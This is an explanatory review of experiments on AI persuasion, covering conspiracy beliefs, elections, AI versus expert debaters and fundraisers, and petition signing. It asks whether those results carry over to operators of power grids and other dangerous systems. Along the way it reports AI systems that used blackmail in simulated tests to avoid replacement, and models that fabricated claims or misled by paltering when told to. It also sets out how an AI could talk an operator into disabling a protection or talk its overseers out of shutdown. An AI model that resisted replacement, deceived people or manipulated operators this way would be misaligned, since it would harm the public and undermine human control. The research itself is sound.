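# AI Persuasion of the Public and of Trained Operators: What the Experiments Show and Where They Stop

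## What persuasion is, how it is measured, and the inference in dispute

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Researchers have studied it mostly by paying members of the public to chat with a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and asking their opinions before and after. Writers on catastrophic risk are often concerned instead with the people who run power grids, weapons and computer systems, and who could hand control of them to an AI or refuse to.

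A survey participant might believe a conspiracy theory, for example that a government staged a terrorist attack on its own citizens. They rate their confidence at 80 out of 100, argue about the theory by text with a chatbot for ten minutes, and then rate their confidence at 60. They are paid a few pounds for the session and don't have to change anything else in their life.

A hypothetical operator is working the night shift in the control room of an electricity grid. An AI system that helps run the grid asks the operator to disable a protective device that disconnects a power line before it overheats. A site rule forbids this without a second signature. The operator knows why the rule exists and that a mistake could black out a city.

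### The inference and its doubters

The disputed inference goes from survey results to control rooms in a few steps. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems already change people's minds in text conversations, and do it better than champion debaters and professional fundraisers. This skill will grow as the systems improve. Most dangerous machinery is operated by people, who can be swayed by words, so a capable enough AI could talk an operator into disabling a protection, or talk its own overseers out of switching it off.

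Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known version of the claim about skill in October 2023, when he predicted in a post that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before" it was superhuman at general intelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reprints it next to a post from October 2026 in which Elon Musk expected super-persuasive AI to overwhelm a great many people, perhaps including himself. Neither post mentions operators. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton drew the conclusion about control in his essay *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution* (2025), writing that people will be unable to turn off an AI much smarter than they are because "it will persuade us not to". AISafety.info's introductory article *AI can win a conflict against us* lists superhuman persuasion, hacking and new weapons among the ways an AI might seize power.

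OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) put both cases on a single scale of persuasive power. A "low" model is about as persuasive as a low-quality article, a "medium" one as a newspaper op-ed or an ordinary conversation, and a "high" one as someone who changes the politics of a whole country. A "critical" model could get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. A single scale implies that more of the skill needed to write a good op-ed will eventually move the operator, which is the point in dispute. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative, and in April 2025 it removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out this change.

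Some versions of the worry require less of the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system might sway the judgment of the people who audit AI systems. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that an AI working against human control could recruit human allies or play people with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). An AI that did this may only have to find somebody who already wants the same thing, and may never have to win an argument with a reluctant operator.

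In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most specific prediction on the other side, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They objected that subjects in one prominent set of tests lost nothing by changing their minds, or at most a £20 bonus that went to charity, and people give to charity anyway. AI's 2026 victory over debaters and fundraisers does not settle the prediction, because the participants rated policies or gave away part of £1.

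Other doubters, such as Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argue that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Tadepalli looked for effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and in foreign influence campaigns, and found almost none. The International AI Safety Report 2026 likewise found little evidence that AI-generated content manipulates people at scale, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. These points apply more to elections than to control rooms, because operators whose job includes reading an AI system's alerts can't ignore them the way voters can ignore a chatbot's text message.

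### Kinds of persuasion

"Persuasion" can refer to many forms of influence, and the two sides do not always mean the same ones. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sorted these forms by how they work on the target, the person someone is trying to persuade. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) built on that scheme to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro.

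*Persuasion* is communication that changes what someone believes, wants or does, whatever means it uses. El-Sayed and colleagues add that the target must be able to resist, at least in theory.

*Rational persuasion* works through reasons and evidence that the target can inspect and reject. *Manipulation* bypasses the target's reasoning, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. *Deception* is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Not all manipulation is deceptive, since a speaker can play on someone's guilt without saying anything false.

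This scheme does not count *coercion* as persuasion. Coercion uses threats, or what El-Sayed and colleagues call "irresistible incentives", to remove the target's options, and it doesn't need to change what the target thinks of them. In 2024 the group set coercion aside as a largely hypothetical ability of AI systems. By the end of 2025, Hinton could cite simulated tests in which AI had used blackmail to avoid being replaced.

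*Social engineering*, a term from computer security, describes a goal more than a mechanism. The goal is to get a person to give access, money or information, usually by deceiving them about who is asking or why. OpenAI's 2023 framework included it under persuasion.

Suppose the AI system in the control room is trying to get the operator to disable the protection. If it showed the operator sensor logs proving that the device is faulty and explained how to check them independently, that would be rational persuasion. If it said nothing false but started a countdown and mentioned a colleague who once hesitated and took the blame, that would be manipulation. Posing as the shift supervisor and citing a work order that does not exist would be both deception and social engineering. Threatening to publish the operator's private messages would be coercion.

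Real cases rarely fit a single category. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about their body. AISafety.info calls payment perhaps the most straightforward way of getting people to do things, but it is also hard to classify, because a bribe that the operator could turn down is neither a threat nor a trick.

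Honest persuasion can also have bad results. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a person who accepts sound reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Similarly, an operator acting on accurate readings could do great damage if one crucial reading was missing.

Simon uses "persuasion" only for rational persuasion and treats manipulation as something else. AISafety.info, by contrast, includes deception, fraud, argument, intimidation and charm. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AI systems to change opinions by supplying information, so their results are direct evidence about argument and only indirect evidence about fraud or intimidation. Even in their experiments, argument is hard to separate from deception, because participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

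### How a persuasion experiment works

The basic design resembles a drug trial. In the first study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants began by rating their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each participant a conversation partner. Most got an AI or a human who tried to persuade them of the position, while the control group got a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations took place by text and lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same position again.

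Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in age, politics, stubbornness, mood and everything else except the conversation. The control conversation accounts for changes unrelated to persuasion. People seldom give exactly the same number twice, and some change their answers after any conversation.

Some invented numbers show the calculation. Both groups start with an average rating of 40. Afterwards the group that heard the arguments averages 54 and the control group 42. The effect is then

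54 − 42 = 12 percentage points (pp),

a percentage point being one step on the scale from 0 to 100. Measuring only the persuaded group's own change would have given 14 points and credited the AI with two that would have appeared anyway. In practice researchers fit a statistical model that also adjusts for each person's starting rating and the issue under discussion, but the model estimates the same kind of difference.

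The measured effect depends heavily on what the control group does. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards to flip over, chosen to favour one side, so their comparison measures what a conversation with an AI adds to one-sided reading. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion with no persuasion at all. A five-point effect in one study is therefore not equivalent to a five-point effect in the other.

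Akbulut and colleagues also varied the instructions to the AI. In one condition, they gave it a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the same goal without directing it to use those techniques, and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. They counted how often the model used manipulative techniques and separately measured how much it influenced people. More frequent manipulation did not reliably go with greater influence. Nine studies of this kind, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, covered public policy, finance and health.

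### What an average effect leaves out

An average shift of 12 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved 12 points, or that 12 people in every hundred went from total disagreement to total agreement and the rest didn't move. The difference matters for a power grid because operators who each move 12 points may all still refuse, but if about one in eight swings completely, an AI that can approach a few dozen of them will probably find one who does.

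People's starting positions also matter. Simon compares a ten-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talking to the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine. Hackenburg and colleagues separately counted people who crossed the midpoint, and found that 48% of those who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI.

When the same researchers went back to participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp. This decay matters to a political campaign that needs votes months later, but not when an AI only has to persuade someone to take a single action right away.

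People's ratings can also change without their behavior changing. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), an early warning that persuasive AI could contribute to a loss of human control, borrows a distinction between opinions and attitudes from the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues. An opinion is the answer a person usually gives to a particular question, while an attitude is their inclination to approach or avoid something, which is closer to what they will do. Newer experiments try to check whether behavior changes too by adding a task with consequences. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to commit to an action in principle and then to commit money, and Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate from a £1 bonus. The stakes in such tasks are small because no ethics board would let researchers talk people into serious harm.

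The average also covers only people who signed up, accepted payment and gave the chatbot their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who would not opt into such conversations may respond differently.

### Six differences between the survey and the control room

The two cases differ in at least six ways, and not all of them favour the operator.

- A survey participant has only to report a belief, but an operator (a trained person with direct control over a system that could do serious harm) has to act on one, possibly at great cost.
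- Most participants lose nothing by changing their minds, while a gatekeeper, someone whose task is to refuse a particular request, earns a salary for saying no.
- Participants form a lay audience, members of the public with no duty or trained role bearing on the question, and operators have trained for the decisions they face.
- An AI might trick an operator into a step that looks safe, or it might need knowing compliance, where the operator understands that the step is harmful or forbidden and takes it anyway.
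- Winning over one participant completes the experiment, but a dangerous system may have locks, alarms and a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to act together.
- Most experiments measure a single conversation between strangers, whereas an operator could work beside the same AI for years and come to trust it.

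## Changing beliefs: the experiments on conspiracy theories and politics

The survey side of that comparison rests on a handful of large experiments. Influential accounts in psychology held that conspiracy beliefs resist evidence because they meet psychological needs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that earlier corrections had failed because the counterevidence was weak and took no account of what the particular believer found convincing. They could test this with a language model because it can answer each person individually.

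### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

In the experiments described in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Talking to AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs*, participants first described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. They rated their belief from 0 to 100, then had a three-round text conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model tried to rebut the evidence given by some participants, and discussed an unrelated topic with the control group. Everyone rated their belief again afterwards, and the researchers followed up with people from the first experiment ten days and two months later.

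Belief in the conspiracy theory discussed fell by about 20% of its starting rating, so someone who began at 80 would typically finish near 64. The drop lasted at least two months and appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation didn't cover also fell. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

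In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an editorial expression of concern about its data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a code-merging error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. *Science* was still evaluating a corrected analysis when it published the notice. That September Costello and colleagues deposited the corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, compared with 2,190 in accounts from 2024, and the drop is again about 20% and still present after two months.

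A reanalysis by the people who made the error is only partly reassuring. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, offered stronger evidence in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, where he said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

### Talking people into one

AI persuasion would be less of a worry for anyone guarding a dangerous system if it only moved people toward the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it can also move them toward conspiracy theories. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, with a starting belief between 25 and 75. They then talked with a chatbot randomly instructed to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false. In three of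 the four experiments, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. The conversations lasted a median of five to ten minutes, and participants typed only about 120 words in total.

On average, the models promoted conspiracy theories about as well as they refuted them. The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that another group had retrained to stop refusing requests, and the second used the ordinary version. The researchers did not detect a difference between promoting and refuting in either experiment. People also rated the chatbot as more informative and more collaborative when it had argued for the conspiracy.

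Truth did have some advantages. Refuting a theory produced more very large changes of mind than promoting it did. A second conversation, in which a fresh model rebutted the false claims one by one, left people believing the theory less than they had at the start of the experiment.

The third experiment repeated the second but added one instruction to the prompt, to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model then failed to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it began laying out the facts and ended up arguing the other side, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the conspiracy, its effect was 64% as large as without the instruction. The instruction did not reduce the effect of arguing against the theory.

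So the promoter kept about two-thirds of its persuasive power even when each of its statements was true. The model selected suggestive facts, dropped their context, and set true statements side by side so that they implied something false. Researchers call this paltering, a form of deception in which no sentence is a lie. An operator who checked an AI's statements one at a time against the instruments might find them all correct and still be misled.

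For the fourth experiment the researchers used four models that were among the most advanced of early 2026, with their developers' normal safeguards in place. The results when they told each model to promote the theory were:

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
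| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When instructed to deceive people, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined outright in another 15.6%, so the people who talked to it ended up better informed. Its developer had evidently found a way to make a capable model behave like this, while the other three developers had not, or had not tried. This behaviour protects against people who want to misuse the model. It is weaker evidence about an AI that has its own reasons to mislead someone, because there would then be no instruction to refuse.

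Of the three models that complied, the one that lied least changed people's beliefs the most. Three models are too few to show a pattern, and larger experiments on political opinions found the opposite tendency.

These shifts are not comparable to the 12 or 13 pp that recur in political studies, though they look bigger. This study deliberately included only people who were undecided, and it had no control group, so its figures are before-and-after changes.

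### What makes a model persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied which features of a model make it persuasive. They ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, varying the model's size, training, instructions and information about the person.

A tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 pp in persuasion. Post-training, the tuning that a developer does after the main training run, accounted for a larger difference of 3.50 pp between two versions of GPT-4o that were released about seven months apart and are thought to be the same size. The researchers estimate that a model trained with a hundred times the computation would gain only 3.19 pp. Whether models become more persuasive as they become more capable therefore depends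 a good deal on what developers choose to tune for.

The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would persuade a person most. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies and the second model picked one. This added 2.32 pp to the 7.3 pp effect of freely available models and made a small one about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The leading commercial models gained 0.63 pp on average.

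Personalisation, a common focus of popular fears about AI, added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect on average and never more than 1 point. Depending on the test, the models knew a participant's starting opinion, their reasons for it, and details such as age, gender and party. An AI could learn far more about a colleague from a year of shared work, so the result doesn't rule out larger gains from knowing someone well.

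The experiment also compared eight sets of instructions. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible achieved 8.34 pp. One told to focus on facts and evidence achieved 10.60 pp, the best of the eight. Two techniques with a good reputation among human campaigners did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience.

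Combining the best model, training and instructions would give an estimated effect of 15.9 percentage points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. In those conversations, however, 30.0% of the AI's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in the average condition.

### Voters in three countries

Elections are a tougher test than policy questions because voters have often made up their minds. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a candidate in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections.

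In the US, chatbots that talked about policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Donald Trump, according to an article on The Good Men Project. In Canada and Poland they moved opposition voters by about 10 points, which David Rand, one of the senior authors, called "shockingly large". The American shift was about four times the effect of conventional advertisements tested in earlier campaigns, though one of the researchers told Scientific American that a couple of points was "not a huge effect". Both descriptions of the American shift seem fair, since political advertisements move voters so little.

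Some participants changed their stated vote as well as their ratings. Canadians whose chatbot favoured Mark Carney were 8.4 pp more likely to say they would vote for him than those whose chatbot favoured his rival, Pierre Poilievre. The equivalent figure was 9.5 pp for Rafał Trzaskowski in Poland and 3.1 pp for Harris in the US.

Telling the model to avoid facts and evidence cut its effect on voting for Poilievre from 7.2 to 2.5 points. This is often the main reason given for thinking that facts drive AI persuasion, but the supplementary results show that the same instruction made no significant difference to voting for Carney or to voters' choices in the first round in Poland.

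Some of the models' claims were inaccurate, and in all three countries Lin and colleagues found more inaccurate claims from models arguing for candidates on the right. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, yet their views still shifted. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science* on this research and the British experiments, judged the models effective persuaders, "although not extraordinarily" so.

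### Against expert humans

Whether AI is unusually persuasive depends on how persuasive people are at the same task. For a while, AI was less persuasive than people. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that a spoken conversation with the model had 65% of the effect of a conversation with a human. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue in favour of immigration and compared its effect with that of a video of a human advocate, chosen because it had worked unusually well in earlier research. They found no detectable difference between the two.

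The experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues began in October 2025 put AI clearly ahead. In the first three studies, participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions without being told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human side included:

- **Random laypeople**, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.
- **Selected laypeople**, who had won a four-round online persuasion tournament. The tournament was their practice, though they learned only whether they had got through each round.
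- **Elite debaters** from world championship competition, who each held about five practice conversations, lasting roughly an hour and a half in all.
- **Professional canvassers**, 19 people from a UK fundraising firm with a median of about 10,000 career conversations behind them. They earned £140 an hour, saw the issues a week in advance, and competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners.

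The experts had every reason to try. They could choose issues and research them beforehand, and cash bonuses ran to £1,000.

AI beat the debaters by 6.0 pp and the professional canvassers by 5.9 pp. The canvassers' effect was 6.9 pp, so the AI moved people almost twice as far as they did. It also out-persuaded both groups of laypeople, and no individual persuader in the first two studies did better. The humans' choice of style didn't explain the gap. In most of their conversations, the humans said they relied more on stories, values or sympathetic listening than on facts, and the AI's lead against those conversations was again 6.0 pp.

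For the second study, the researchers gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record, and see what the AI would have said at important moments. Separately, the researchers made the AI wait about as long as a debater before replying and write messages of about a debater's length.

Length proved awkward, because the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore reset the target every day so that the average would come out right by the end:

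next target = (debaters' average − share of data collected × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of data collected)

Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words and the AI had averaged 60 by the halfway point. The new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words. The method worked tolerably well, as the figures from the first two studies show:

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
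|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |

The restricted AI tied with the coached debaters, so message for message it was about as persuasive as a coached champion. That is impressive, but it is not superpersuasion, an ability clearly beyond the most persuasive humans. The AI was superhuman in its output, producing five times as many words almost instantly.

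The set-up slowed the humans down because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Every conversation also took place by text. A professional might have narrowed the gap if allowed to use prepared answers or speak aloud.

An AI would therefore lose the persuasive advantage measured in these experiments if it were restricted to brief, slow messages, but would keep it if it routinely sent operators long technical explanations.

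### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words persuade people because they contain more checkable claims. These are specific factual statements that someone could verify, such as "this scheme cut waiting times by a fifth". The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted AI.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's views moved. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between the unrestricted AI and humans was too small to distinguish from zero. The number of claims also predicted how far views moved better than word count did. When the researchers restricted the AI, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, while ratings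 of feeling understood and enjoyment fell by about half as much.

The 2025 experiments had already pointed to the same mechanism, with each additional claim associated with a gain of about 0.30 pp. At that rate, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the restricted AI's effect by 7.5 pp, but the reduction was 4.2 pp. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and instructions, but it suggests diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 helps a good deal, but there is no reason to expect an equal further gain from going to 370.

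The number of claims mattered much more than their accuracy. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasive effects. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

However, when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model in the 2025 experiments to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims. A model that has run out of good evidence can keep making claims without it, and the listener, who cannot check anything during the conversation, finds them just as credible.

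The evidence for this mechanism is strong but not decisive, because nobody changed the number of claims while holding everything else fixed. Restricting the AI changed both the speed and length of its messages, and either might matter for other reasons, for example because a fast stream of long messages leaves little time to think of objections. Research on conspiracy theories offers some further support. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. Papers on the later conspiracy experiments cite that work as evidence that facts are what persuade people.

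It is also unclear why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possibilities. Each claim might persuade a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong.

In a control room, it would matter whether an AI persuades through the number of its arguments or by finding one that convinces. A trained operator should be less swayed by a long list, having seen many long fault reports that came to nothing. The search for one convincing argument is more worrying, because there may be one that would convince even an expert, and a system that can try 37 arguments in 15 minutes has a fair chance of finding it.

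### How long the effects last

The effects on political opinions partly faded. In the 2025 British experiments, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained one month after participants talked to GPT-4o. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, roughly a third of the effect persisted for more than a month. The immigration arguments that Chen and colleagues tested still had a detectable effect after five weeks, whether they came from the chatbot or the human video.

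The longest follow-up came in September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people who had taken part in the first three studies five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp but was still detectable. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from more than 5 pp to 1.5 pp.

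The effect that remained after ten months was small, but it counts against a common objection to survey experiments, that participants tell researchers what they seem to want to hear, because that kind of politeness should not last so long. It also counts against the idea that AI wins only shallow agreement that wears off unusually fast, since 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans' effect.

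The drop in conspiracy beliefs seems to last longer than changes in political opinion, and was still present after two months. This may be because news, friends and party loyalties keep influencing people's political opinions, while few people hear new arguments about the moon landing in a given month. No experiment covered here tested that explanation. If it is right, an operator's belief about a piece of equipment would last until something in the daily work contradicted it, which could take an hour or a year depending on the equipment.

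### What the target has to bring

Persuasion that works by supplying claims depends on people reading them. The unrestricted AI sent each participant about 1,700 words, at nearly 300 words a message over a median of six turns, and participants were paid about £12 an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that such conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere. A field experiment in which the persuasion was covert, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), is consistent with that caution. Operators have less choice about whether to read the claims, because their job includes reading what the system tells them.

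If AI persuades people by giving them information, its claims should also have more effect on people who have not heard them before. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 pp among people with less prior knowledge and 5.4 pp among people with more. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small. These figures measure only AI's lead over humans, so they do not show how much less the better-informed people changed their views in total.

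Earlier campaign research found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about, and the voter experiments loosely hint at the same thing. Americans, who had been hearing about Trump for years, shifted their views much less than Canadians or Poles did. But the three countries differ in many other ways, including party loyalty.

None of this evidence extends to professional expertise. A survey participant who is well informed about housing policy has read some articles about it, whereas a grid operator has spent years with the same equipment, already knows most of the true things an AI could say about it, and has instruments to check many of the false ones. An AI could more easily tell the operator something new about things the operator cannot see, such as the condition of a substation 200 miles away or a forecast that only the AI has run. The operator may know little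 more about these than a member of the public does.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies* pooled all four conspiracy experiments and found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. More educated people were slightly more resistant, and political views made no reliable difference. An operator who works with an AI every day might well come to trust it, which would tend to make them easier to persuade, but their frequent use would tend to make them harder to persuade.

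Finally, participants in these studies lost nothing by changing their minds, and there are signs that even a slight consequence matters. In the last of the conspiracy experiments, participants also drafted a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Refuting the theory cut the proportion who would share a post supporting it by 23.9 pp. Promoting it raised that proportion by 8.8 pp with Claude, 8.5 pp with Grok and about 4 pp with Gemini. None of these increases was statistically significant, although all three models had raised private belief by 16 points or more. The researchers suspect that people are more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong can damage their reputation, though the posts in this experiment were hypothetical and put nobody's reputation at risk.

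## From stated belief to costly action

A survey participant can move a slider from 30 to 40 without risk, but acting on the new opinion can require money or time and endanger a reputation or a job. A person may therefore come to favor an action and still not take it. Participants' reluctance to share conspiracy posts already hinted at this gap between opinion and action.

Each act can be thought of as having a threshold, the level of willingness at which a person will do it. Signing a petition has a low threshold, and disabling a protective device against the rules has a very high one. A ten-point rise in willingness changes the behaviour only of people who started less than ten points below the threshold, while everyone else becomes more willing but acts as before.

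### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that people's willingness to do what an AI asks follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 20, which puts about two-thirds of them between 10 and 50. Persuasion then adds 10 points to everyone. The share of people above a threshold t is

share = 1 − Φ((t − mean) ÷ standard deviation)

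where Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. For an ordinary act with a threshold of 50, the calculation before persuasion is (50 − 30) ÷ 20 = 1, and 16% of a bell curve lies more than one standard deviation above the mean. An extreme act might have a threshold of 95.

| Act | Share willing before | Share willing after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
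| Ordinary (threshold 50) | 16% | 31% | about 2 times |
| Extreme (threshold 95) | 0.06% | 0.3% | about 5 times |

After persuasion, 997 people in every 1,000 still refuse to commit the extreme act, and the AI would have to add 65 points to bring even the average person to the threshold. An AI that needed one particular operator to do something extreme would almost certainly fail.

Yet the rate of extreme acts grows fivefold, from about 6 people in 10,000 to 30. That matters if an AI can try many people and needs only one to comply. If it approached 1,000 operators who each decided independently, the chance that at least one would comply would rise from 44% to 95%. With 20 operators, the chance would rise from about 1% to 6%.

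The fivefold figure depends on the shape of the curve. If a few people would do the extreme thing whatever the AI told them, the number complying would start higher and persuasion would multiply it by less. The example also assumes that a change of opinion produces an equal change in willingness to act. Experiments that measure behaviour can test that assumption, at least for acts that require little sacrifice.

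### Signing and giving

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants talked with an AI for about seven minutes on average. The researchers had told the AI to persuade them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or pig welfare, without revealing that aim. A control group discussed a neutral topic. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

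The conversation made people 12.8 pp more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 pp more likely in the second. The first experiment also included other acts:

- **Choosing where money went.** Participants had raised some money for the organisation and could redirect it to another charity at no cost to themselves. The conversation made them 11.3 pp more likely to leave it where it was.
- **Giving their own money.** They donated an extra 4.9% of a bonus of between 50p and £4, or about 8p.
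- **Making an effort.** They could click up to 100 times to earn 3p a click for the organisation. The conversation added 2.3 clicks, and this effect stopped being significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

The units differ, so these figures don't form a neat scale, but the effects were weakest where participants had to give something up.

More surprisingly, supplying information was not the best way to get signatures, although earlier research had found it worked best for changing attitudes. In the first experiment, prompts to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but they did no better at producing signatures (12 pp against 13 pp). In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies, and information about the issue came last for signatures, at 16.2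 pp. Getting people to make a concrete plan produced 21.2 pp, and leading them through a series of small commitments produced 20.6 pp. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies did best, at 23.7 pp.

The correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so how much a version or strategy changed attitudes was almost no help in predicting how many signatures it would get.

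That finding compares versions of a conversation, so it does not show that the individuals who changed their minds were no likelier to sign. With so few versions, the data also can't rule out a moderate relationship. The separate evidence on mechanism is firmer because it is consistent across both experiments. Conversations from which people said they had learned more changed attitudes more (a correlation of about 0.86) but did not produce more signatures.

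Attitudes also changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who had. Political scientists draw a similar distinction between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. The threshold picture predicts part of this, since supporters start closer to signing, but it does not explain why facts changed opinions without adding signatures.

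An AI trying to get a protective device disabled might therefore do best with an operator who already considers the device a nuisance. Giving that operator a plan for disabling it on the night shift might achieve more than another argument about the device. AI's lead over human experts in changing opinions would then be a poor guide to the danger, because that lead comes from supplying large numbers of claims.

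### Against professional fundraisers

In the fourth study of their contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether that lead extends to action. They chose a cause that suited the humans, Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked by text with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with a chatbot about a non-political topic, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers told the model to explain what a donation achieves in practice, because this kind of information had helped get people to act.

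Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus and the AI raised them by 21.3 points. The 14.7-point difference is about 15p per person. The AI persuaded 6.0 percentage points more people to give something than the canvassers did, and those who gave also gave more.

This is the best evidence that AI can outdo professionals at getting people to act, and it suggests that AI's advantage isn't confined to opinions. But the stakes were tiny. AppcoUK's own figures work out at £36.50 per donor, and nobody knows whether the AI would keep its lead at that level. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that the researchers overstated the result and that it may not extend to real donation decisions.

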